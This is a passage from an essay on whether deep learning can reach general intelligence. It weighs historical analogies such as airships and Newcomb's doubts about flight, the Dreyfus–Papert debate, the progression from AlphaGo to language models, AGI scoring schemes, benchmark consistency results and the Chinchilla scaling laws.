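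Newcomb also admitted that his law applied only to enlarged copies of the same machine. Bell had pointed out that a designer could avoid this limit by changing the model, in effect combining many small machines into one. Newcomb's law was therefore a limit on one design, like the proof that the taxi network can't learn a starting charge.

Newcomb's other main objection was about landing. Only speed keeps an aeroplane up, so he asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" He thought no inventor had answered this even on paper. He didn't know that glider pilots had already been landing without engines for years, and that the Wrights had done it over a thousand times.

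In the same essay, Newcomb dismissed the idea of a balloon with a vacuum inside, because no known substance could be both thin enough to float and strong enough to resist air pressure. Nobody has managed to build one still. This argument covered every known material, whatever the design, whereas his argument against aeroplanes left out changes in speed, shape and engine. Someone who wants to show that deep learning has a limit needs an argument as general as the one about the vacuum balloon.

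Newcomb argued from a general rule that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover something their predecessors had no idea of. He thought a successful aeroplane might need a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. His guess was reasonable, but the Wrights needed only a corrected coefficient, better wings, a way to steer and an engine. The view that general intelligence requires a fundamental breakthrough resembles Newcomb's.

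Wilbur Wright, who knew far more about gliders, made a similar mistake. After the disappointing flights of 1901, he predicted that people would fly one day, but not in his lifetime. Orville remembered it as "Not within a thousand years". The brothers made their first powered flight a little over two years later. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they were almost ready to give up when an invitation to speak to a society of engineers made Wilbur go back over their results. He had known that the gliders performed badly, but not that much of the shortfall came from a wrong number in a formula. An expert's pessimism about a stalled technology is weak evidence if the expert doesn't know why it has stalled.

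Stories like these are popular with people who want to dismiss critics of a new technology. But people remember Newcomb because he was wrong, and the many skeptics who were right about inventions that failed are less famous. Newcomb's essay also gives an example of people attempting something impossible. For centuries, they tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which mathematicians eventually proved cannot be done.

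### Gunpowder, piles of rock and steamships

In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Dionysus imagines a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who, after two centuries of progress in gunpowder weapons, warns that they will one day destroy whole cities and calls for a Gunpowder Safety Committee. He is roughly right, since nuclear weapons can do this. But nobody in 1400 had discovered uranium or knew what an isotope was, and Dionysus argues that the committee could have done nothing to help. A more sensible engineer tells him to worry about cannons that might soon break the city's walls.

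Another commenter, Deiseach, describes a Stone Age man who piles up some rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Dubai, the skyscraper now called the Burj Khalifa. Both are towers, but piling up more rocks will never produce a slender spire, because rock has the wrong properties. His descendants will have to learn to make iron and then steel, and to develop algebra and mechanics. Deiseach adds that the chemistry of iron ore, which made the skyscraper possible, would at first seem unrelated to tall buildings.

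Dionysus accepts that the engineer has spotted a real trend and denies only that he can prepare for where it leads. Deiseach denies that piling up rocks leads to the skyscraper at all, which is close to Brooks's view of present AI methods. But whether piling up rocks can reach the goal depends on how one describes the goal. A wide enough pile can be much taller than any skyscraper, as mountains show, but it can't stand that high on a narrow base with usable floors inside. Similarly, whether deep learning has fallen short of general intelligence depends partly on how one defines it.

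Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that such comparisons mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever chose them. Comparing AI to a past false alarm suggests that it is nothing to fear, while comparing it to a danger that turned out to be real suggests the opposite. In his Constantinople example, the people worrying about later AI risks are right if today's risks are like noisy fireworks and the later ones are like Ottoman cannons, but wrong if today's risks are like the cannons and the later ones are like nuclear weapons. The history of gunpowder doesn't show which version fits AI.

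Alexander's reply applies equally to the airship, because someone could just as easily have chosen a technology that kept improving with size, such as the steamship in Newcomb's essay. If a shipbuilder doubles every dimension of a steamship, it can carry eight times as much but meets only four times the water resistance at the same speed, so the resistance per tonne of cargo halves. After three doublings, it falls to an eighth. Newcomb credited this law with the great growth of ocean steamers in his time.

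The same essay describes steamships, which get better as they grow, and flying machines, which by Newcomb's law get worse. Someone who judged either machine by the other would have expected too much of giant flying machines or too little of large ships. To tell which of them deep learning resembles, researchers have to measure how its abilities grow with its costs. A larger steamship is still only a steamship, though, so even a favourable result would leave open whether growth will bring deep learning new kinds of ability, as is claimed.

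### When an analogy counts as evidence

Some analogies have worked very well, so Alexander's point doesn't show that all of them are useless. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attract laboratory electricity, so he suggested, correctly, that they would attract lightning too, and added, "Let the experiment be made." In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument from analogy. He reasoned that other planets might well have inhabitants because they orbit the Sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and several have moons.

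In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to tell good analogies from bad ones. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out her conditions and the objections to them. An analogical argument lists features shared by a familiar case, such as the Earth, and an unfamiliar one, such as Mars, and infers that they share one more. Hesse's central requirement is that the shared features be causally connected to the inferred one in the familiar case. Having a moon does little to explain why the Earth has life, so finding moons around Mars adds little to the case for life there. She also required that the two cases not be known to differ in any feature that matters to this causal connection.

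The philosopher Paul Bartha revised these conditions in 2010. His first condition, prior association, requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the inferred one. This connection can be causal, a mathematical proof, or a strong correlation. Franklin relied on a correlation, since he had no theory of why electricity with the other twelve features should be attracted to points. Bartha's second condition, potential for generalization, requires a reason to think the same connection could hold in the unfamiliar case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

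An analogy based on a real causal connection can still fail. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton gives the example of the ether. Sound needs air and water waves need water, so nineteenth-century physicists concluded that light waves must also travel through a medium, which they called the ether. Sound and water waves do depend on a medium, but light turned out not to need one. Newcomb also relied on the ether, and hoped that controlling it might one day allow people to overcome gravity. Norton concludes that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that whether an analogy is good depends on particular facts about the things compared. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal rule, though he offers conditions for judging individual arguments.

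### Testing the airship comparison

The airship comparison starts with features that airships share with deep learning and infers that deep learning has a limit too.

| Feature of airships | Does deep learning share it? | Does it cause the airship's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of improvement | Yes | No |
| Great usefulness, whether or not it reaches the distant goal | Yes | No |
| Lift that depends on the density of the surrounding air | No known equivalent | Yes |

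The comparison between airships and deep learning fails Hesse's causal condition, because the features they are known to share don't explain why airships can't reach the Moon. Rockets and steamships also improved for a long time and were useful along the way.

The comparison fails Bartha's first condition for the same reason, at least if the connection has to be causal. If a correlation is enough, the comparison might pass. Someone would have to survey many technologies and find that most of those that improved quickly and proved useful still never reached the distant goals people had set for them. Airships could then be an example of a real pattern. But neither Brooks nor the commenters offer such a survey, and a few well-chosen examples aren't enough to establish the pattern.

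The comparison meets the second condition more easily. Nothing rules out a hidden limit in deep learning, so the kind of connection that holds for airships could hold there too. Philosophers distinguish between making a conclusion more probable and making it worth investigating, and the airship comparison can do the second by giving people a reason to look for anything deep learning might depend on that could run out.

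The optimists' arguments don't meet these standards either. Newcomb was wrong to doubt flying machines, but that doesn't show that critics of deep learning are wrong, because an expert's doubts don't cause a technology to succeed. To use the Wright brothers as evidence, optimists would have to identify something that caused the brothers' success and show that deep learning has it too.

The comparison would be much stronger if a critic found a limit on deep learning like the one air places on airships. Such a limit would exist if, for example, deep learning needed ever more text written by people, no other training signal could replace it, and the supply ran out before the systems became generally intelligent. But then the facts about data would be enough to establish the critic's conclusion, and the airship would only help to explain it.

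## Narrow and general systems: a difference of degree or of kind

Anyone who treats each new AI system as progress towards general intelligence assumes that narrow skill and general intelligence lie on one scale. Many critics of AI think that general intelligence is a different kind of thing, and that a system could keep acquiring skills indefinitely without getting closer to it. The dispute began about sixty years ago, over programs that did not use deep learning.

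### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as progress towards a distant goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of early AI, adopted the term. Mitchell quotes his description of the fallacy as the belief that AI research had been "inching along a continuum" towards real intelligence from the start, and that even a trivial improvement to a program brought it closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

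People can recognize a child's first step as the start of walking because they know that children who take one soon learn to walk. Nobody has yet watched a machine become generally intelligent by a route that everyone accepts, so nobody can identify the first steps toward general intelligence in the same way.

Mitchell revived the argument in 2021 with three examples. Commentators hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described Watson, its quiz-playing system, as a first step into a new era of computing. Others called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a step toward general intelligence. The argument fits Deep Blue well, since its special chess chips were useless for anything else. GPT-3 is a harder case, because OpenAI developed the same design into its later, far more general models.

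*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports a more cautious version from a talk by Mitchell, in which a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from a person's, and advances in the first may not apply to the second. The first-step fallacy supports no stronger conclusion. It shows that success at chess doesn't prove that general intelligence is closer, but it provides no evidence that the two are unrelated.

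To show a difference in kind, a critic has to say what general intelligence has that narrow systems lack. Dreyfus and Mitchell both point to common sense. Mitchell also stresses the ability to apply a lesson from one situation to another that is relevantly similar. At the same workshop, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined intelligence as knowing "what to do when you don't know what to do", and contrasted it with the competence of insect larvae, which do useful things without understanding why. These proposals are reasonable, but the abilities they describe seem to come in degrees. For example, a system might apply a lesson to very similar situations but not to less similar ones.

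### What Dreyfus got right, and Papert's reply

Most AI researchers of the 1960s worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to follow. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four types and argued that digital computers could be programmed to do only two of them. He argued that the other two depended on human abilities such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the incidental. Progress on those two would have to wait for a completely different sort of computer, and he considered the brain the only existing prototype. He counted draughts among the programmable activities, but not chess or Go.

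One of Dreyfus's examples was betting on horses. A gambler can start with the horses' past results, but the winner might depend on whether a jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod. No programmer can list everything that might matter. A preface to his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) explains that people pick out what is relevant without first going through everything else. Dreyfus traced this ability to their having bodies and long practice in using them.

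Events in the 1980s largely confirmed his view of symbolic AI. Companies built expert systems, which applied rules that human experts had written down for a particular field. According to Mitchell, these systems often failed in new situations because the experts also relied on common sense without being aware of it, and so never wrote it down.

But this was a failure of one method. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves later described two rival camps in early AI. One used computers to manipulate symbols, and the other used them to model the brain, with learning and statistics in place of logic. Deep learning comes from the second camp. A network learns patterns from examples, so nobody has to list the relevant facts in advance. The best evidence for Dreyfus's criticism therefore concerns a method that deep learning has mostly replaced.

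The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert wrote a furious reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus treated whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some could play it to some degree. He also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do. On betting on horses, Papert agreed that a machine that ignored some facts would sometimes do worse than a person, but pointed out that the same is true of every human gambler.

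The difference between draughts and chess shows why quantities matter. Papert accepted averages of about 7 legal moves per position in draughts and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead then means considering 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in draughts and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. A computer about 6,200 times as fast could therefore search chess as deeply as a slower one searched draughts.

Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play against one at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Both ran on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about where the limits of digital computers lie.

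Papert was too optimistic about the field as a whole. He declared that AI was not stagnating, but by the mid-1970s official reviews in Britain and the United States had judged its prospects very poor and funding had fallen sharply. Chess programs kept getting better, but symbolic AI still didn't produce common sense. Dreyfus had no good argument for his boundary, as Papert said, but he was right that symbolic AI wasn't leading where its supporters thought.

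### From one board game to many tasks

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the terms "narrow" and "general" can be useful, but that treating them as two separate kinds of thing leads to confusion. He imagines a formula that makes parole decisions from a prisoner's crime and age, which is so narrow that asking it to play chess makes no sense. A trained Go program looks just as narrow, but the learning algorithm that produced it can also produce a chess program. He considers that algorithm to be somewhere between narrow and general.

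Google DeepMind's game-playing systems and the models that came after them show how much the answer has changed.

| System | What stayed the same across tasks | What people changed for each task |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Nothing, as it played only Go | Not applicable |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The learning algorithm and the general design of the network | The rules, the encoding of the board and moves, and all the weights |
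| MuZero (2019) | A learning algorithm that also learned how each game behaves | The encoding, some settings and all the weights |
| Gato (2022) | One network with one set of weights | The examples it learned from |
| GPT-3 (2020) and later language models | One set of weights, and text as a common format | Often only the prompt |

AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. When choosing a move, it also searched through possible continuations. Its programmers gave it inputs designed for Go, such as how many stones a move would capture.

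AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, from the rules and self-play, without human games. It reached championship level at chess within a day. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess couldn't play shogi. Only the training procedure was general, and it too had limits. Alexander notes that AlphaZero could not learn to invent rockets, because rocket design isn't a game that a program can play against itself while observing its mistakes.

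AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what would happen after each move. MuZero learned to predict what it needed for planning, such as future rewards and good moves, so it could also play 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. It still needed a separate set of weights for each game. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on many games in a simulated three-dimensional world. Alexander reports that these agents made decent attempts at hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag the first time they encountered those games.

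Gato, a single network of about 1.2 billion weights, could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and it achieved at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. But it learned its control tasks by imitation, largely of specialised reinforcement learning systems that people had to build first. What it had learned also didn't always help with new tasks, and gave it no advantage on a boxing game that DeepMind had left out of its training.

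Language models changed how people give a system a task. A user could describe a task in a sentence or give a few examples, and GPT-3 would attempt translation, arithmetic or a poem using the same weights. Developers still train models further for demanding work such as programming, but a user can usually switch tasks without changing the model.

This history supports Alexander's view that learning systems can become gradually more general. It is weaker evidence that enlarging one design can achieve this. Gato had no search and no self-play, the two methods behind AlphaZero's success, and GPT-3 came from a separate line of research on text. All of these systems used neural networks and gradient descent, but researchers repeatedly changed what the networks learned from and how people used them. The series therefore counts more against the claim about the whole approach than against the claim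 about scale.

### Replies to Mitchell

In a forum comment on Mitchell's paper in April 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo partly agreed with her. He thought people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up a task from a few examples. If the gap is between learning from a lot of data and learning from a little, a system that can learn some tasks from a few examples narrows that gap.

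Mitchell had also argued that people misjudge what is hard for machines, since computers beat champions at chess but struggle with tasks that small children find easy. Ngo replied that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too.

*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021), a post on another forum, argues that even chess was less narrow than Mitchell implied, because its techniques carried over to other problems that a program can solve by searching through possible moves. The reviewer also guesses that a chess program has 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1%, which would put GPT-3 a factor of 1,000 above the chess program and only a factor of 100 below full generality. The reviewer admits that these figures come from a crude rule of thumb, and the argument assumes that narrow and general systems lie on the same scale, which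 Mitchell denies. The reviewer still accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, and expects the same effort to produce less progress over time.

### Rats, whales and people

Alexander expects a fairly straight path to general intelligence mainly because of biology. He writes that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger, and even have something in common with insect brains. Evolution therefore seems to have produced human intelligence mostly by enlarging a basic working brain. If so, engineers might do something similar with neural networks.

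The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has shown that brains scale differently in rodents and primates. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so brain size grows much faster than the number of neurons. She calculated in 2009 that a brain built like a rat's would weigh about 35 kilograms if it had the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, which weighs about 1.5 kilograms. Primates pack their neurons more tightly, and the human brain has about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. Alexander's argument therefore works better for monkeys than for rats, whose brains would have become impractical long before they had as many neurons as a human brain.

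The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation either. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice as many as a person. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than we realise, but nobody has observed them doing mathematics.

Charles Darwin thought the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that he was wrong. They accept that animals can learn about relations they can perceive, but think only humans reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy. Pigeons and baboons, for example, can learn to tell a display of sixteen identical pictures from one of sixteen different pictures, but they do much worse when the display has only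 two pictures. Penn and colleagues conclude that the animals are judging how varied a display looks and have no abstract idea of sameness.

Later experiments have weakened this case. In 2015, Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows that had learned to match identical items could also match pairs by relation. When shown two identical shapes, the crows chose another pair of identical shapes over a pair of different ones, without training on that task.

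Penn and colleagues think that human brains gained an extra system on top of the one they share with other animals. Even if they are right, the question about AI stays open, because that system would still be made of neurons, and a modest change in the brain can produce a difference in kind between minds. But Alexander's argument doesn't show that gradient descent can find a network like the brain, and he says that machines may need a breakthrough to match human motivation and attention.

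### Two formulas for generality

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of any agent with a single formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be anything from a coin-guessing game to a simulated city. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can simulate it. Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

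Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.25, while a generalist that earned 0.8 in all three would score 0.23. The example shows how much weight the formula gives to simple environments, although a specialist's advantage usually shrinks when there are very many environments.

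Nobody can use the formula directly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language used to measure it, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

Chollet's measure, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, takes account of what a score like this leaves out. In a simplified form, it is

efficiency = how different the test is from what the system has already seen ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

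averaged over a chosen set of tasks. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to master chess. Alexander reckons that people get good after a few thousand, so AlphaZero needed something like ten thousand times as much experience. The difficulty is in measuring prior knowledge. A person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and a language model may have read thousands of books on chess before its first game. Chollet's ARC puzzles try to get round this by requiring only very basic knowledge.

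Neither formula can reveal a difference in kind, because both place every system on one scale by design. They can show how far apart two systems are, but not whether the same training could bring one to the other's level.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities instead of using a single formula. Its October 2025 results were as follows.

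| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which was tested with tasks such as summarising a story from the day before. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's lead author, and his colleagues warn that a system can hide a weakness like this by relying on a strength instead. For example, a model with a large working memory can reread a whole project every time it answers, but this takes a lot of computation and works badly for tasks that last weeks.

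Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. A complete lack of memory lowers the ten-ability score by only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the weight given to each ability is a choice, even though the list of abilities comes from an established theory of human intelligence.

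The total is an ordinary average, a method that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which gives GPT-5 zero because its memory score is zero. If that score rose to 1, the ordinary total would go from 57 to 58, but the multiplied version would go from 0 to about 49. The choice of average therefore determines whether the same small improvement looks like a minor step or a new kind of system.

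Psychologists have another reason to think of human intelligence as one thing, which is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single general factor, called g, accounts for much of this pattern. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory behind the ten abilities as a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

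AI models show a similar pattern. In a 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and a common factor accounted for most of the differences in their scores. Larger models generally scored higher on this factor.

This is good evidence that developers don't have to improve each skill separately, but it doesn't show that each model relies on a single ability. Large department stores sell more shoes and more lamps than small ones, but selling shoes doesn't help them sell lamps. Similarly, a model with more data and computing power may simply have learned more about everything. The method also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all 591 models had scored zero on a test of storing memories, that test would not have affected the common factor.

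### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives more recent evidence of how uneven models' abilities are. By then, AI had helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow, which supported Ngo's guess about mathematics. Yet some leading models still couldn't reliably count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

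Researchers at Google wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. The researchers estimated how often each of 18 models would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
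| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Some drop is expected, since a model that was right 97.8% of the time and made its mistakes at random would be right all 16 times on only 70% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its mistakes were concentrated in about 11 of the 544 questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. It almost always got the others right. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always got wrong and half from questions they got right only sometimes.

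Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability a question tests. A model that couldn't count objects should fail all four questions in a counting family, but in most of the families that a leading model failed, it had trouble with only one question. A skeptic could reply that someone who understood counting wouldn't fail because the picture was different. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused hardly any trouble. In 8% of wrong answers, the models accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle when the question had changed a detail, which does look like reliance on memory.

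People also make mistakes on these questions. Individual volunteers, working without calculators or other tools, correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family. That is lower than the best models' scores, even though the study included only questions that at least three of four volunteers got right. The study didn't test whether people could answer 16 in a row, so it doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models.

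The study shows that people and models find different things hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but were good at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The researchers picked questions that earlier models got wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use. But the results are hard to fit on a single scale from narrow to general, because people did better on some of the easy questions and models did better on others.

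### Why a continuum doesn't guarantee arrival

Even if narrow and general systems differ only in degree, the method that produced the early improvement may not be able to produce the rest, just as a balloon cannot reach the Moon even though height is continuous.

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more across the ten abilities. At that rate, a later model would reach 100 in early 2029. But as long as the score for storing memories stays at zero, no model can score more than 90, even if the total rises smoothly until then.

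A difference in kind between narrow and general systems wouldn't prove that deep learning can't reach general intelligence. A network that can only play chess and one that can follow written instructions on almost any subject seem to differ in kind, yet researchers trained both by gradient descent. A critic who identified something unique about general intelligence would still have to explain why training can't produce it.

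Looking at which weaknesses shrink as developers improve their models is more useful. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55% to 97.5%, but on visual questions only from 67% to 70%. Newer models improved far more on vision. Claude Fable 5.1 was consistent on 31% of the families of visual questions and Fable 5.2 on 62%, while GPT-6 Astra was consistent on 74% and GPT-6.2 Astra on 90%. Vision was therefore further from a limit than the Gemini result alone might suggest. Storing memories is a better candidate for a real limit on present systems. The score for it didn't change between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the obvious reason is that neither model's weights change while people use it.

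## Whether more computing power and data are enough

A nineteenth-century shipbuilder could calculate how much a steamship's efficiency would improve with its size. Since 2020, AI researchers have similarly used formulas called scaling laws to predict a language model's error from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The error has kept falling as developers have increased their spending, which is the main reason to think that present methods could achieve much more.

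### The formula and an example

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and training text, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from its limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

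For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, N^a is about 1,148, so the size term is 406.4/1,148, or 0.35. The data term is 0.54, and the total loss is 2.58. Making both the model and its data ten times as large divides the size term by about 2.2 and the data term by about 1.9. It also takes 100 times as much calculation, because the model uses every weight for every token.

| Weights | Tokens | Calculation needed | Predicted loss | Improvement | Typical probability given to the correct token |
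|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | – | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 0.45 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 0.22 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1 million | 1.80 | 0.11 | 16.5% |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 100 million | 1.75 | 0.055 | 17.4% |

Every step removes about half of the remaining avoidable error, with no size at which this stops, but it also takes 100 times as much computing power as the last step and brings half the improvement. Optimists can correctly cite the first fact and pessimists the second. The lower rows are partly guesses, since the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion weights.

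E is a limit on how predictable text is, so it does not show that deep learning is limited in the way airships were. Even someone who understood coins perfectly would be wrong about half of all tosses. A model whose loss had fallen to E would predict text, including new scientific papers, as well as anything could, and it would be strange to call that a failure of intelligence.

### How later work revised the fits

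Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an earlier law in 2020. Under that law, a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers therefore built huge models and trained them on relatively little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model's size and training data should grow in about the same proportion, with roughly 20 tokens per weight. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the 2022 formula, Gopher's size term was 0.05 and its data term was 0.25, so more text could improve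 it much more than more weights could. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests.

The 2020 result was off partly because of how Kaplan's group set the size of the steps in gradient descent. Developers shrink these steps as training goes on, and a model does best if they become small just as the run ends. Kaplan's group used one schedule for every model and took some results from partway through, when the steps were still large. This made short runs look worse than they should have. Most of the group's models were also very small.

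The 2022 law also has problems. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, list wide margins of error and disagreements between DeepMind's three methods. They also found that the number of weights in each model was ambiguous by up to 15%, though the advice of about 20 tokens per weight still held when they repeated the fit with different counts. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula is poor at predicting the loss of larger models from smaller ones, and gets worse as the gap in computing power grows. The law is therefore a better guide to dividing a given amount of computing power between model size and data than to predicting the results of using far more.

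Developers don't always follow the advice to train on 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company also has to pay to run the model afterwards, and small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained its Llama models on far more text than the ratio calls for, according to *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024).

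### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, and this usually helped at first. But as computers became cheaper, programs that relied on search or learning overtook these. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had put so much work into the methods that were overtaken.

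The scaling hypothesis, which the writer Gwern Branwen set out in a 2020 essay of that name, is a bolder claim. It holds that neural networks will acquire more and more general abilities as they grow and learn from more data, because those abilities are the best way to reduce their error. A small language model can reduce its error by learning spelling and common phrases. Much of the remaining error is then in places where the next word depends on arithmetic or on what a character in a story knows, and the model can only improve there by learning something about arithmetic or people.

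Sutton's essay makes a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis, which people often cite it to support. He recommends methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper, but predicting human text may or may not be one of them. Text is a record of what people know, so he can doubt language models without contradicting himself. A defender of language models could reply that nobody wrote rules of grammar or physics into them, and that Sutton recommends leaving such rules out.

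### Why a lower loss need not bring a given ability

The scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text, and we can tell very little from it about any particular skill. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens includes one multiplication whose answer is a single token. If learning to multiply raises the probability a model gives the right answer from 0.001 to 0.9, its loss on that token falls from 6.9 to 0.1, but its average loss for the page falls by less than 0.007. The model could lower its average loss by the same amount by getting slightly better at punctuation.

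This makes the small improvements at the bottom of the table hard to interpret. The last one, 0.055, is eight times the gain from learning to multiply in this example. It could include several important new skills or none. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the loss helps predict what a model can do, but that this relationship can disappear on data unlike the training data. General intelligence requires coping with unfamiliar tasks, so this is a serious gap in the argument from scaling laws.

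### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Scores stay close to random guessing as models grow, then rise sharply past some size. Nobody could have used the smaller models' scores to predict the rise.

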